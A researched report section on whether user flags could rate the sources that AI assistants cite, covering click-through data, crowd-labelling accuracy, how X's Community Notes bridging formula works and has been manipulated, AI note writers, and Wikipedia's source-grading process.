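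People's own views also affect what they choose to check. *Trust the crowd*, a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, cites earlier research showing that volunteers more often check claims made by people with opposing views. Their corrections may still be right, since an opponent may be the person most willing to look for a real mistake. X's Community Notes tries to counter this bias by publishing a note only after a diverse group of users has rated it helpful. A plain flag count has no such safeguard, and it would also get few reports on subjects that nobody feels strongly about, such as extension cords.

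Allen and colleagues give another reason to prefer invited raters. Anyone can flood an open reporting system with false flags, but a platform that picks raters at random for each article can screen out suspicious accounts first. An attacker would then need to control a large share of all accounts to be picked often enough to affect the ratings. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence for a panel than for a flag button.

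### Few people open the sources

A user can flag a link without opening it, but that flag reflects only their existing opinion of the site. Users have to read the page to judge it, and few people do.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on only about 1% of visits to results pages that had one. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one.

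The 1% is approximate. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, so some people may have seen different links. Google called the method flawed and the choice of searches skewed. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the great majority of users would still not look at the evidence.

A newer experiment gives stronger evidence that the summaries cause people to open fewer websites. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* reports that Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group in January and February 2026. For searches that would have produced an Overview, people made 0.62 clicks per search on unpaid results when it was hidden and 0.37 when it was shown. They were equally satisfied with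 Google either way. The experiment did not count clicks on cited sources separately, so it doesn't update the 1% figure.

Figures for chatbots are patchier. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* reports on a leaked OpenAI file about one publisher's pages. ChatGPT showed links to one top-performing page 610,775 times, and users clicked 4,238 times (0.69%). The best page had a click rate of 1.68%, and most of the others had 0.1% or less. A leaked file about one publisher is weak evidence, although the rates are of the same order of magnitude as Pew's.

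People describe themselves as more diligent. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news habits, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports 4% from the same survey, but that is a share of all respondents, and only about a tenth of people use chatbots for news each week. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

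Surveys and click logs measure different things. Someone who says they "often" click may do so for one answer in ten, and people may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible. In the Reuters survey, chatbot users who click through are much more likely than search or social media users to do so to verify a fact (44%) or check the source (43%). The few people who open a source may therefore be unusually attentive to its quality, which would help flagging.

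Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy does not make them check its references much either. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but the students knew they were assessing accuracy, so they probably checked more than ordinary users do.

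No operator of a major assistant appears to publish how often its users report a source. If people read a source before reporting it, the rate of reports per answer must be well below the click rate, because most readers will have no complaint and some who do won't report it.

### Can ratings of answers fill the gap?

Votes on whole answers, which operators might use instead, may not reliably identify bad sources. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people assess answers that four AI search engines produced in early 2023. Only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and the answers people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

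Liu and colleagues suspected that this happened because some engines copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but brought in irrelevant material that made the answers read worse. The engines they tested are long out of date, and newer assistants may not show the same pattern. But the study showed that users who vote for an answer because it reads well can end up favouring one that is badly sourced.

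Later evidence comes from Search Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI search systems and choose a winner. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 24,069 of its conversations from spring 2025, about half of them rated by users, and found that the quality of the cited news outlets had no significant effect on which answer people preferred. Miroyan and colleagues, who published the dataset, found that people favoured answers with more citations even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Nobody had asked these users to judge the sources, so they may still have been able to recognise bad ones. But if an operator lowered a site's trust score because it often appeared in losing answers, the score would mostly reflect things other than the site's quality.

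### Spam, phishing and blocked sites

Email providers have relied on user reports for much longer than AI companies have. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite studies in which people asked to sort messages into spam and legitimate mail got 3–7% wrong. They suggest that labels from "report spam" buttons may be less accurate, partly because providers must assume that every unreported message is legitimate. These errors are honest mistakes rather than deliberate abuse of the button.

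They also examined 80,476 emails that volunteers had labelled on the website SpamOrHam. Two volunteers who labelled the same message disagreed 10% of the time. Compared with experts' careful labels, the volunteers mislabelled about 4% of the spam and more than 10% of the legitimate mail. They were reading strangers' messages, and it is hard to know whether somebody else wanted a newsletter. It is similarly hard for users to judge whether to flag a page on an unfamiliar subject.

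Labels with this many errors can still be useful. Cormack and Kołcz trained a range of spam filters on the volunteers' labels. The best filter disagreed with the experts on only about 1.8% of messages and the worst on about 6%, compared with 6.9% for the volunteers themselves. A filter learns what spam generally looks like from many messages, so scattered mistakes have less effect. These results are the best argument for using flags as training data, but the argument depends on the mistakes being scattered. If 200 accounts all mislabel the same kind of page, the filter will learn the mistake.

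Volunteer systems also tend to depend on a few people. On the website PhishTank, anyone can report pages they suspect of phishing (imitating a bank or another company to steal passwords) and vote on other people's reports. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, found that the most active users dominated the results and that people who took part less often made far more mistakes. PhishTank was also much slower to reach decisions than a commercial service. Phishing is easier to judge than the quality of a source, because users only have to decide whether a page belongs to the company it appears to come from.

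Google used user reports more cautiously in 2011. It had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own search results. When it launched a ranking change against low-quality sites, later known as Panda, it left the block data out of the ranking and used it to check the change. The change affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. Google took this as independent confirmation that the change was working, and that April it began using the blocks in ranking for some high-confidence cases. The comparison covered only sites that many people had blocked, so it doesn't show whether a handful of blocks against a small site would be accurate.

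### How many flags would be correct?

Even careful users will send many mistaken flags if most of the sources they open are good. The share of flags that are correct depends on three numbers:

correct share = (*b* × *f*<sub>bad</sub>) ÷ (*b* × *f*<sub>bad</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *f*<sub>good</sub>)

Here *b* is the share of opened sources that are bad, *f*<sub>bad</sub> is the chance that a user who opens a bad source flags it, and *f*<sub>good</sub> is the chance that a user who opens a good source flags it by mistake.

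As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the sources users open are bad, and that users flag 2% of the bad ones and 0.2% of the good ones. If users open 100,000 sources, the 5,000 bad ones get 100 flags and the 95,000 good ones get 190. Only 100 of the 290 flags, about 34%, are correct, even though users were ten times as likely to flag a bad source as a good one.

Persuading people to flag more would not fix this. If users flagged twice as many good and bad sources, the operator would receive 580 flags, and still only 34% would be correct. Reducing mistakes would help much more, since 84% of flags would be correct if users flagged only 0.02% of good sources. The share of bad sources matters just as much. If only 1% of opened sources were bad, 9% of flags would be correct at the original flagging rates.

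The SpamOrHam labels show the same effect with real data. About 57% of those emails were spam, and when the volunteers called a message spam, they were right 92% of the time. At the same error rates, in a collection with only 5% spam, 32% of the messages they called spam would have been spam.

A flag that is correct 34% of the time is still useful for deciding what to review. To find one bad source, a reviewer would have to check 20 opened sources chosen at random, but only about three flagged ones. Automatically lowering a site's trust score after each flag would be much harder to justify, because two in three penalties would fall on good sources.

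### Small sites get very few honest flags

With enough readers, the operator can compare flagging rates instead of relying on single flags. At the rates in the example, a bad page that 1,000 people open would collect about 20 flags and a good one about two, a clear difference. But many cited sites get far fewer readers. According to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of four assistants found some domains that came up repeatedly and many others that the assistants hardly ever cited.

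The table continues the invented example and assumes that users open one in every hundred citations, a higher rate than the leaked OpenAI file shows for most pages.

| Times cited per month | Times opened | Honest flags if the site is bad | Honest flags if the site is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

An attacker would need to add about 180 false flags a month to make a good site in the top row look as bad as a truly bad one. In the middle row, two a month would be enough. A bad site in the bottom row would collect between two and three honest flags a year, so three people with one account each could give a good site of that size more flags than that in an afternoon.

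Dividing flags by openings does not solve the problem, because one false flag from ten openings is a rate of 10%, five times the rate at which honest users flag a bad site. The operator could wait for ten flags before acting, but honest users would take more than four years to flag a bad site in the bottom row ten times, while an attacker with ten accounts could still supply ten flags in a day.

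## What do Community Notes show about requiring agreement between opponents?

When a site has few readers, a small group's flags can easily outnumber the honest ones. One possible defence is to look at who agrees with whom instead of just counting reports. Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking programme on the social network X, has done this on a large scale since 2022. It uses bridging, which counts support only to the extent that it comes from people who usually disagree.

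A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a note of a sentence or two, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows it under the post if the ratings meet certain conditions. In the pilot, which began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, the note with the most "helpful" ratings appeared. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, report that volunteers tended to approve notes by their political allies and to label their opponents' posts misleading. The company therefore replaced the majority vote with a bridging formula, and Meta later built its own programme on the same published code.

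### How the formula works

X turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then models each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

- μ is a baseline shared by all ratings, about 0.17 in X's data.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's generosity. Somebody who calls nearly everything helpful has a high value.
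- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's own score, the part of its support that the other terms don't explain.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that stands for viewpoint. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.

The system estimates people's positions from their past ratings, without being told how they vote. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up on opposite sides of zero. On X, these positions mostly correspond to politics, but the formula doesn't require that. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives the example of a country where contributors' ratings depend mainly on whether they support a particular football star. The formula would then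 test for agreement between fans and non-fans, however divided the country was over politics.

X fits all these numbers together, looking for values that predict the real ratings well while penalizing large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalties as 0.15 on the baseline, generosity and note score, and 0.03 on the positions. Because the penalty on positions is smaller, the calculation explains as much support as it can by shared viewpoint and credits the note with what is left. The basic rule is to show a note if its score, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is above 0.40 and its position, *f*<sub>n</sub>, is between −0.5 and 0.5.

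### A worked example

Suppose that μ is 0.17, every rater has a generosity of 0, and earlier ratings have already fixed the raters' positions. The calculation then has to find only *i*<sub>n</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub>. It chooses the pair that gives the lowest value of:

average of (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × *i*<sub>n</sub>² + 0.03 × *f*<sub>n</sub>²

Suppose ten people with a viewpoint score of +0.5 all rate a note "helpful". The baseline accounts for 0.17 of each rating of 1, which leaves 0.83 to explain. Explaining 0.4 of that through the note's score would add a penalty of 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024. Explaining the same 0.4 through viewpoint would require an *f*<sub>n</sub> of 0.8, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and would add a smaller penalty of 0.03 × 0.8² ≈ 0.019. The best fit uses both, with viewpoint explaining 0.43, the note's score explaining 0.35, and 0.05 left as error. X would not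 show the note, because its score of 0.35 is below the 0.40 needed.

If five of the ten are at −0.5 instead, a shared viewpoint can't explain why both groups like the note. Any value of *f*<sub>n</sub> that improved the prediction for one group would worsen it for the other, so *f*<sub>n</sub> stays at 0. The note's score rises to 0.83 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.72, and the note passes. The table includes two other cases.

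| Ratings | *i*<sub>n</sub> | *f*<sub>n</sub> | Passes the basic rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "helpful" from +0.5 | 0.35 | 0.86 | No |
| 5 "helpful" from +0.5, 5 "not helpful" from −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 | No |
| 9 "helpful" from +0.5, 1 "helpful" from −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 5 "helpful" from +0.5, 5 "helpful" from −0.5 | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |

Adding more supporters from the same side would not raise the score, because this calculation averages the errors. A thousand people at +0.5 would produce the same 0.35 as ten. X's live version scales the penalties differently, so extra ratings make some difference, but the score in this example could never rise above 0.37. The strength of bridging is that it keeps one-sided support from getting the note approved, as it would be in an ordinary vote.

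The weakness is in how the system identifies opponents. Suppose one person controls all ten accounts and has spent some weeks rating other notes, using five accounts to favour one political side and five to favour the other. The two groups reach +0.5 and −0.5. When all ten accounts rate the note "helpful", the calculation uses the same numbers as before and again gives 0.72, because nothing in the formula measures whether the raters are different people.

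The third row shows how much a single rating from the other side can do. A campaign with nine genuine supporters would need only one account that looked like an opponent's. To guard against this, X also requires a note to have at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero, and sometimes more (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, *Gaming Consensus*, 2026).

### Good notes, but few and late

The notes that X shows are mostly good. *The trust-consensus paradox* (2025), by de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, cites a study that found 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation to be accurate. The three researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, also checked the 50 notes with the most "helpful" ratings and found that 64% cited a broad range of reliable sources. People across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, and trust them more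 than plain warning labels, mainly because the notes explain what is wrong.

But opponents can agree on a note without anyone having checked its sources carefully. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that notes rated helpful contained dozens of links to Kremlin-affiliated sites, including some in the Pravda network. Some of those notes may have linked to a site only to show where a claim began.

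Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. In tests that showed notes to only some users, those who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post, according to the review by Mohammadi and colleagues. Another study in the review found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note was attached. But notes took 15 hours to appear on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Halving the remaining activity would prevent roughly a tenth of the total.

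Estimates of the delay vary because researchers measure from different starting points and because a few slow notes raise the averages. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes published between January 2021 and January 2025. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median of 15.6 hours between a post and its note in the year to March 2025. This is far too long for fast-moving stories. De la Fuente and colleagues also collected 50 widely seen false posts about two hurricanes that hit the United States in autumn 2024. Only 10% had a visible note, and the median delay was 46 hours.

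Delay would matter much less for the sources that assistants cite. A post gets most of its readers on the first day, but an assistant can keep citing a bad buying guide for months, so a verdict that took a week would still protect most of the people who ask for buying advice.

Coverage is a more serious problem. Only 8.3% of the notes in the four-year period reached "helpful" status, and about 88% were still waiting for a verdict. Some of the waiting notes didn't deserve to appear, because they were wrong, unnecessary or duplicates of better ones. But others had hardly any ratings or had strong support from only one side, and the formula can't help either group.

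Political notes often fall into the second group. De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 most-voted notes about the 2024 American elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had shown only two. One of the notes X had not shown corrected the false claim that the 2020 election was stolen, on which the public disagrees despite clear evidence. Bridging measures agreement, so it fails on false claims that one side continues to believe. When notes on political posts did appear, they took a median of 13.2 hours, compared with 16.8 for other notes.

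Volunteers whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing them. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of note writers in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% in late 2024. The share of notes that X shows also fell, from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% by May 2025.

### AI note writers

In late 2025 X began to let approved AI accounts write notes, while people still rated them. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, analysed the public data from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and that their share had reached 12.7% by March.

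X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The difference was especially large for political notes, where X showed 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human ones. Among notes that raters either accepted or rejected, they accepted 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. Raters more often praised the AI notes for addressing the claim directly and citing good sources, and less often criticised them as opinionated or argumentative.

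The AI and human writers had somewhat different tasks. AI accounts can write notes only on posts they consider misleading, while about 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading. The two groups also chose different posts, but the gap appeared in every month and every main topic, so it is unlikely to come only from that choice. A "helpful" verdict shows that raters on both sides accepted a note, but it isn't an independent check of the note's accuracy.

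The AI writers' main weakness was judging when a post needed a correction. In 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on their notes, raters said the post didn't need a note, often because it was a joke. A program that checked cited sources could make a similar mistake by flagging a satirical article as false even though the assistant had presented it as satire.

Raters cast 304 ratings for every AI-written note that X showed, compared with 908 for every human-written one. An assistant's operator could similarly use a program to turn a user's unexplained flag into a short, sourced complaint, which would be easier for other people to judge. But people would still have to judge it, and R Street Institute counted 7,040 AI-written notes that were waiting only because too few people had rated them.

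A small number of AI writers could also gain a lot of influence. The 24 accounts wrote 13.9% of all the notes that X showed, and X has not identified the people behind them. The Oversight Board warns that someone could tune an AI writer to choose evidence that favors one side while sounding neutral. Meta told the board that it has no plans to let AI accounts submit notes.

### The versions at Meta and TikTok

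In 2025 Meta replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. That September it reported 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, about 6% of which it had published. TikTok, which kept its professional fact-checkers, had 80,000 contributors when it launched a similar feature, Footnotes, in July 2025.

By September 2026, Meta's Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors, who had produced over 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats these as published notes and calculates only 0.036 per contributor. More than 200 million Americans saw at least one note in July, so notes can reach a large audience, but this number doesn't measure what share of false posts they correct.

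Independent checks of that share are less encouraging. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This is a hard test, because volunteers may have been correcting other posts that the website ignored. Mantzarlis's later review of the American midterm elections, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), found that volunteers put notes on politicians' posts but didn't always use them to check facts. Meta exempts politicians' posts from professional fact-checking, so volunteers can add notes to posts that the old programme didn't cover.

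### How easily can attackers defeat it?

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings. This let them decide which notes deserved to appear and which raters were honest, which nobody knows for certain with real ratings. Each full-size simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. The dishonest raters gave normal ratings to notes that didn't deserve to appear, which made them look like ordinary volunteers. On notes that did, they swapped their "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings.

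Once these raters made up about 12% of all raters, they could keep every good note from appearing by attacking them all, and the only notes that did appear were ones that shouldn't have. X discards the ratings of people who match the final verdict less than two thirds of the time, and this filter worked well against smaller groups. Above 12%, however, the attackers changed the verdicts themselves, so their ratings matched and the filter no longer caught them.

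A more realistic attacker would suppress only notes that hurt one side. When honest raters were not polarised, attackers needed to be about 20% of raters to do this, and notes leaning the other way were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or rated mostly one side's notes, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Even with no attackers or polarisation, the formula hid about 30–40% of the good notes.

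The 5–20% range is a share of all raters. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. But the simulated attackers were spread across all the notes, which averaged only 92 ratings each, while real attackers can target a few. The simulation therefore shows that enough attackers can defeat the formula, but not how many accounts an attack on one note would take. It also covered only the core scoring and the rater filter, without X's checks for accounts that vote together.

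Selvam and colleagues came closer to answering that question using X's real data up to January 2025. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but have an interest in how it looks. They first tested whether an attacker could place accounts on both sides. They trained a small model to predict, from a note's text alone, what score and position the formula would give it. They then simulated 100 new accounts, each rating 100 existing notes as someone at its intended position would. The accounts ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4.

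Next they took notes less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked, and calculated how many more ratings each would need to pass 0.40. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten, for different limits on how far from zero the attacker's accounts could be.

| Notes with a score below | Accounts from −0.4 to +0.4 | Accounts from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |
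| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The study's headline figure, 10.7% of the notes scoring below the median, assumes accounts across the whole range of positions that real users occupy. The simulated accounts reached a narrower range, which lowers the figure to 7.0%. In both cases, the attack mostly works on notes that already have a fair amount of support, and ten ratings can't overcome rejection by both sides. This may be enough for an attacker, since a misleading note with some real appeal is more useful than an absurd one.

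Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating sometimes raises a note's score. In the worked example, ten "helpful" ratings from raters at +0.5 gave the note a score of 0.35. If somebody at +1 then rates it "not helpful", the score rises to 0.58 and the note passes the basic rule. The formula had attributed much of the support to the raters' shared viewpoint. An objection from somebody further out on the same side weakens that explanation, so the formula attributes more of the support to the note itself. An operator who copied the formula would have to explain to users why a complaint can raise the score of the item they complained about.

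The attack figures cover only the core formula, and X has several other safeguards:

- It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and can discard those ratings or recalculate the score without them.
- It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings.
- If many raters attach complaints such as unreliable sources, the note needs a score of 0.50 instead of 0.40.
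- Once a note appears, more people see and rate it, so a bad one can lose its place.

These safeguards would stop some of the attacks in the table, but nobody has published how many. The rule requiring four "helpful" ratings from each side does little to stop them, because the attacker has already prepared accounts on both sides. Searching for accounts that vote alike should work better against a group that reuses its accounts on many notes than against one that targets a single note. X has also begun comparing each score with one based only on ratings it requested from contributors.

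### Attempts to remove real notes

Bridging also makes it harder, but not impossible, for a one-sided attack to take down a note. Suppose a note has a score of 0.72 from five "helpful" ratings on each side. Bringing it below 0.40 would take ten "not helpful" ratings if they all came from raters at −0.5, but only six if three came from each side. X sometimes keeps a note up until its score falls below 0.39, which would take one more rating in each case.

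Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful and wrote their own notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

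An unusually high share of the notes on those tweets disappeared. That fits the calculation that a handful of ratings can be enough, but it doesn't prove that these five accounts caused it. Other Conservative supporters could have voted the same way without coordinating, and notes on political posts disappear easily anyway. The group also failed to remove some notes, and some of its objections were correct. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. Unlike the two studies, this case involved the live system, and whatever safeguards X had at the time did not stop the group from voting on note after note.

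Other campaigns happened in public. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as not helpful. The note disappeared about a day later. The investigators found at least 20 similar requests by that channel and one other. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured and asked followers to vote down the note correcting the claim. Within an hour the note received a surge of "not helpful" ratings, and X then removed it. Another influencer made 24 such requests in 2024, and half of the posts involved no longer have a visible note.

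In these cases real people followed a public request, which is brigading without Sybil accounts. The timing suggests that the requests probably worked, but a note can also lose its status because more neutral readers arrive. De la Fuente and colleagues looked for foreign influence operations in X's data and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation. Meta also told the Oversight Board that it had detected no gaming of its own programme. Outsiders couldn't check this when the board wrote its opinion, because Meta had not released its ratings data.

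X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. This let Indicator and the researchers do their work, but it also lets an attacker calculate where each account stands. An assistant's operator could keep its scores secret to make attacks harder, but journalists would then be much less likely to discover a group like the five British accounts.

### Rating a source instead of a note

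Community Notes asks people to rate a specific correction that comes with a reason and usually a link. Opponents can agree on the correction even if they disagree about the person who wrote the post. A flag on a source often contains no argument for them to assess. People asked whether a newspaper is reliable may rate its politics, but they can check a complaint that a particular article misreports a drug trial. An operator who wanted to use bridging would therefore do better to collect ratings of reasoned complaints than of websites.

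A mistaken note also does less harm than a mistaken cut to a site's trust score would. Meta doesn't reduce the distribution of posts that receive notes, and readers can see the note and judge it for themselves. A lower trust score would affect everyone's answers without showing anyone why.

There would also be far fewer raters. X's notes average about 69 ratings each, and most still have no verdict. In the invented example of flagging rates, a bad site that an assistant cited 10,000 times a month received two honest flags a month. Collecting four from each side, X's minimum for "helpful" ratings, would take at least four months. For a bad site cited 1,000 times a month, it would take more than three years. The formula also learns people's positions from what they approve of as well as what they reject. Flags record only what they reject, so the operator would have to ask satisfied readers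 for ratings too.

Many disputes about sources have nothing to do with left and right. A dispute over a page on liver tablets may divide customers from doctors, or the seller from everybody else. Positions learned from political ratings would be little help in telling which raters were independent of each other. The operator could add more lines to the formula, but Selvam and colleagues warn that it might then bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like a humorous tone. The operator would also need more ratings to estimate each rater's position on every line.

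One advantage of politics is that it motivates people to take part. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which contributors with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable loss of quality. When the subject is a product such as extension cords, the people most motivated to flag a page may be those who sell the product.

A commercial attacker would also find it easier to look like a broad coalition. The cord maker from the earlier example could use its 200 accounts to rate political news for a few weeks, half from each side, before turning to the safety agency's page. A large company might not even need fake accounts, because its employees support different parties. If it asked them all to flag a competitor, the formula would count their flags as agreement between people who usually disagree. X's search for accounts that vote alike might detect the pattern,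 but bridging itself would treat it as strong evidence.

Finally, most users of assistants have never rated a source, so the operator cannot estimate their positions. Placing them at 0, in the middle, would make new accounts the most effective ones an attacker could have. In the worked example, ten "helpful" ratings from people at 0 give a score of 0.72, the same as five from each side, because viewpoint cannot explain their agreement. Ignoring users without a history would prevent this but would also exclude nearly everybody.

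X handles this by making people apply. Contributors need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and they must rate other people's notes well before they can write their own. An assistant's operator could recruit a similar group and ask its members to rate many sources over several months. Their ratings would reveal much about their politics, which the Oversight Board considers a serious risk for contributors in repressive countries. If enough members rated the same material, the operator could apply the formula much as X does. But it would be running a standing panel of volunteers, and the flag button would mainly be a way for users to suggest what the panel should review.

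## What does Wikipedia show about judging sources by discussion?

Wikipedia's volunteers grade sources, whereas X's volunteers rate notes about posts. Wikipedia's volunteers face the same organised groups and political quarrels as X's, but they settle cases by argument. This requires people who will give reasons and others who will check them, instead of the rating history that bridging needs for every participant.

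### How editors grade a source

An editor who doubts a source can raise it on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page. Others reply with evidence, such as quotations the source invented or its good record of correcting errors. For a harder case, somebody opens a request for comment, a formal discussion of one question that Wikipedia advertises to other editors. An editor who took no part then judges the arguments by Wikipedia's policies and writes a statement of the outcome. This editor doesn't simply count votes, and can side with five people who link to stories a newspaper made up over 20 who defend the paper because they like it.

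Editors summarise the results for frequently discussed sources in the perennial sources list, which dates from 2018. It has five main grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Has a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking | *The New York Times*, CNN |
| Marginally reliable | Editors disagree, or it depends on the case | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally not use it | *The Federalist*, Daily Kos |
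| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial facts about itself | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, usually because of spam | Natural News, The Points Guy |

A site can be both deprecated and blacklisted. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, an editor who tries to link to a blacklisted site gets an error message, but the software accepts a source that is only deprecated.

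*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) counted only 356 web domains on the list in September 2021, of which 36 were deprecated and 18 blacklisted. Sites are usually missing just because editors haven't argued about them often enough. The same study found that once a source was deprecated or blacklisted, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two thirds. Editors seem to act on the grades, although some may already have been removing these sources.

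Some grades may rest on very little discussion. According to the preface to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a source needs either two significant discussions or one uninterrupted request for comment to be listed. A noticeboard discussion with the source's name in its heading can count as significant with only two participants. Four comments could therefore be enough to get an obscure source listed, and a small group could easily supply them.

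The grades also depend on subject and date, so the earlier formula's trust(*p*) becomes something closer to trust(*p*, subject, date). Editors treat the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled AI-generated articles. They could not agree about the two years in between.

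Editors can reopen any grade. In 2019 they deprecated the broadcaster 112 Ukraine along with other outlets linked to Russian disinformation. A year later, somebody pointed out that editors had never discussed 112 Ukraine individually. They held a second discussion and changed its grade to generally unreliable, according to Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Editors have also changed Fox News's grade several times. They called it generally reliable in 2010, withdrew that grade for its politics and science coverage in 2020, rated that coverage marginally reliable in 2022, and had lowered it to generally unreliable by June 2024.

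### One decision from start to finish

Wikipedia deprecated its first source, the *Daily Mail*, in February 2017, after a formal discussion of the newspaper's record on fact-checking and fabrication. A more recent decision concerned archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages. English Wikipedia linked to it nearly 690,000 times, mostly as a backup for pages that had disappeared. In January 2026, archive.today began a denial-of-service attack on a small blog, using a script that made visitors' browsers take part.

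*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, *The Signpost*, recounts what followed. An editor raised the script on a technical discussion page on 5 February, and a request for comment began two days later. According to a summary quoted by Pixel Envy, the three options were to keep the links, remove them all, or keep the old ones and discourage new ones.

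Those who wanted to keep the links argued that many vanished pages survived only on archive.today. Opponents objected to sending readers to a site that ran malicious code in their browsers. Both sides could look up earlier decisions about the site. In 2013, editors had blacklisted it after an unapproved bot began adding links to it across Wikipedia. The bot's operator had said they owned the site. Editors overturned the blacklisting in a 2016 discussion.

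On 18 February editors found evidence that the site's operator had altered stored pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the name of the blog's owner. An archive is useful as evidence only if nobody changes the copies, so the finding badly damaged the case for keeping the site. The discussion closed on 20 February after 13 days, with more than 200 participants. The closer found a consensus to deprecate the site at once, remove links to it and add it to the spam blacklist as soon as practicable.

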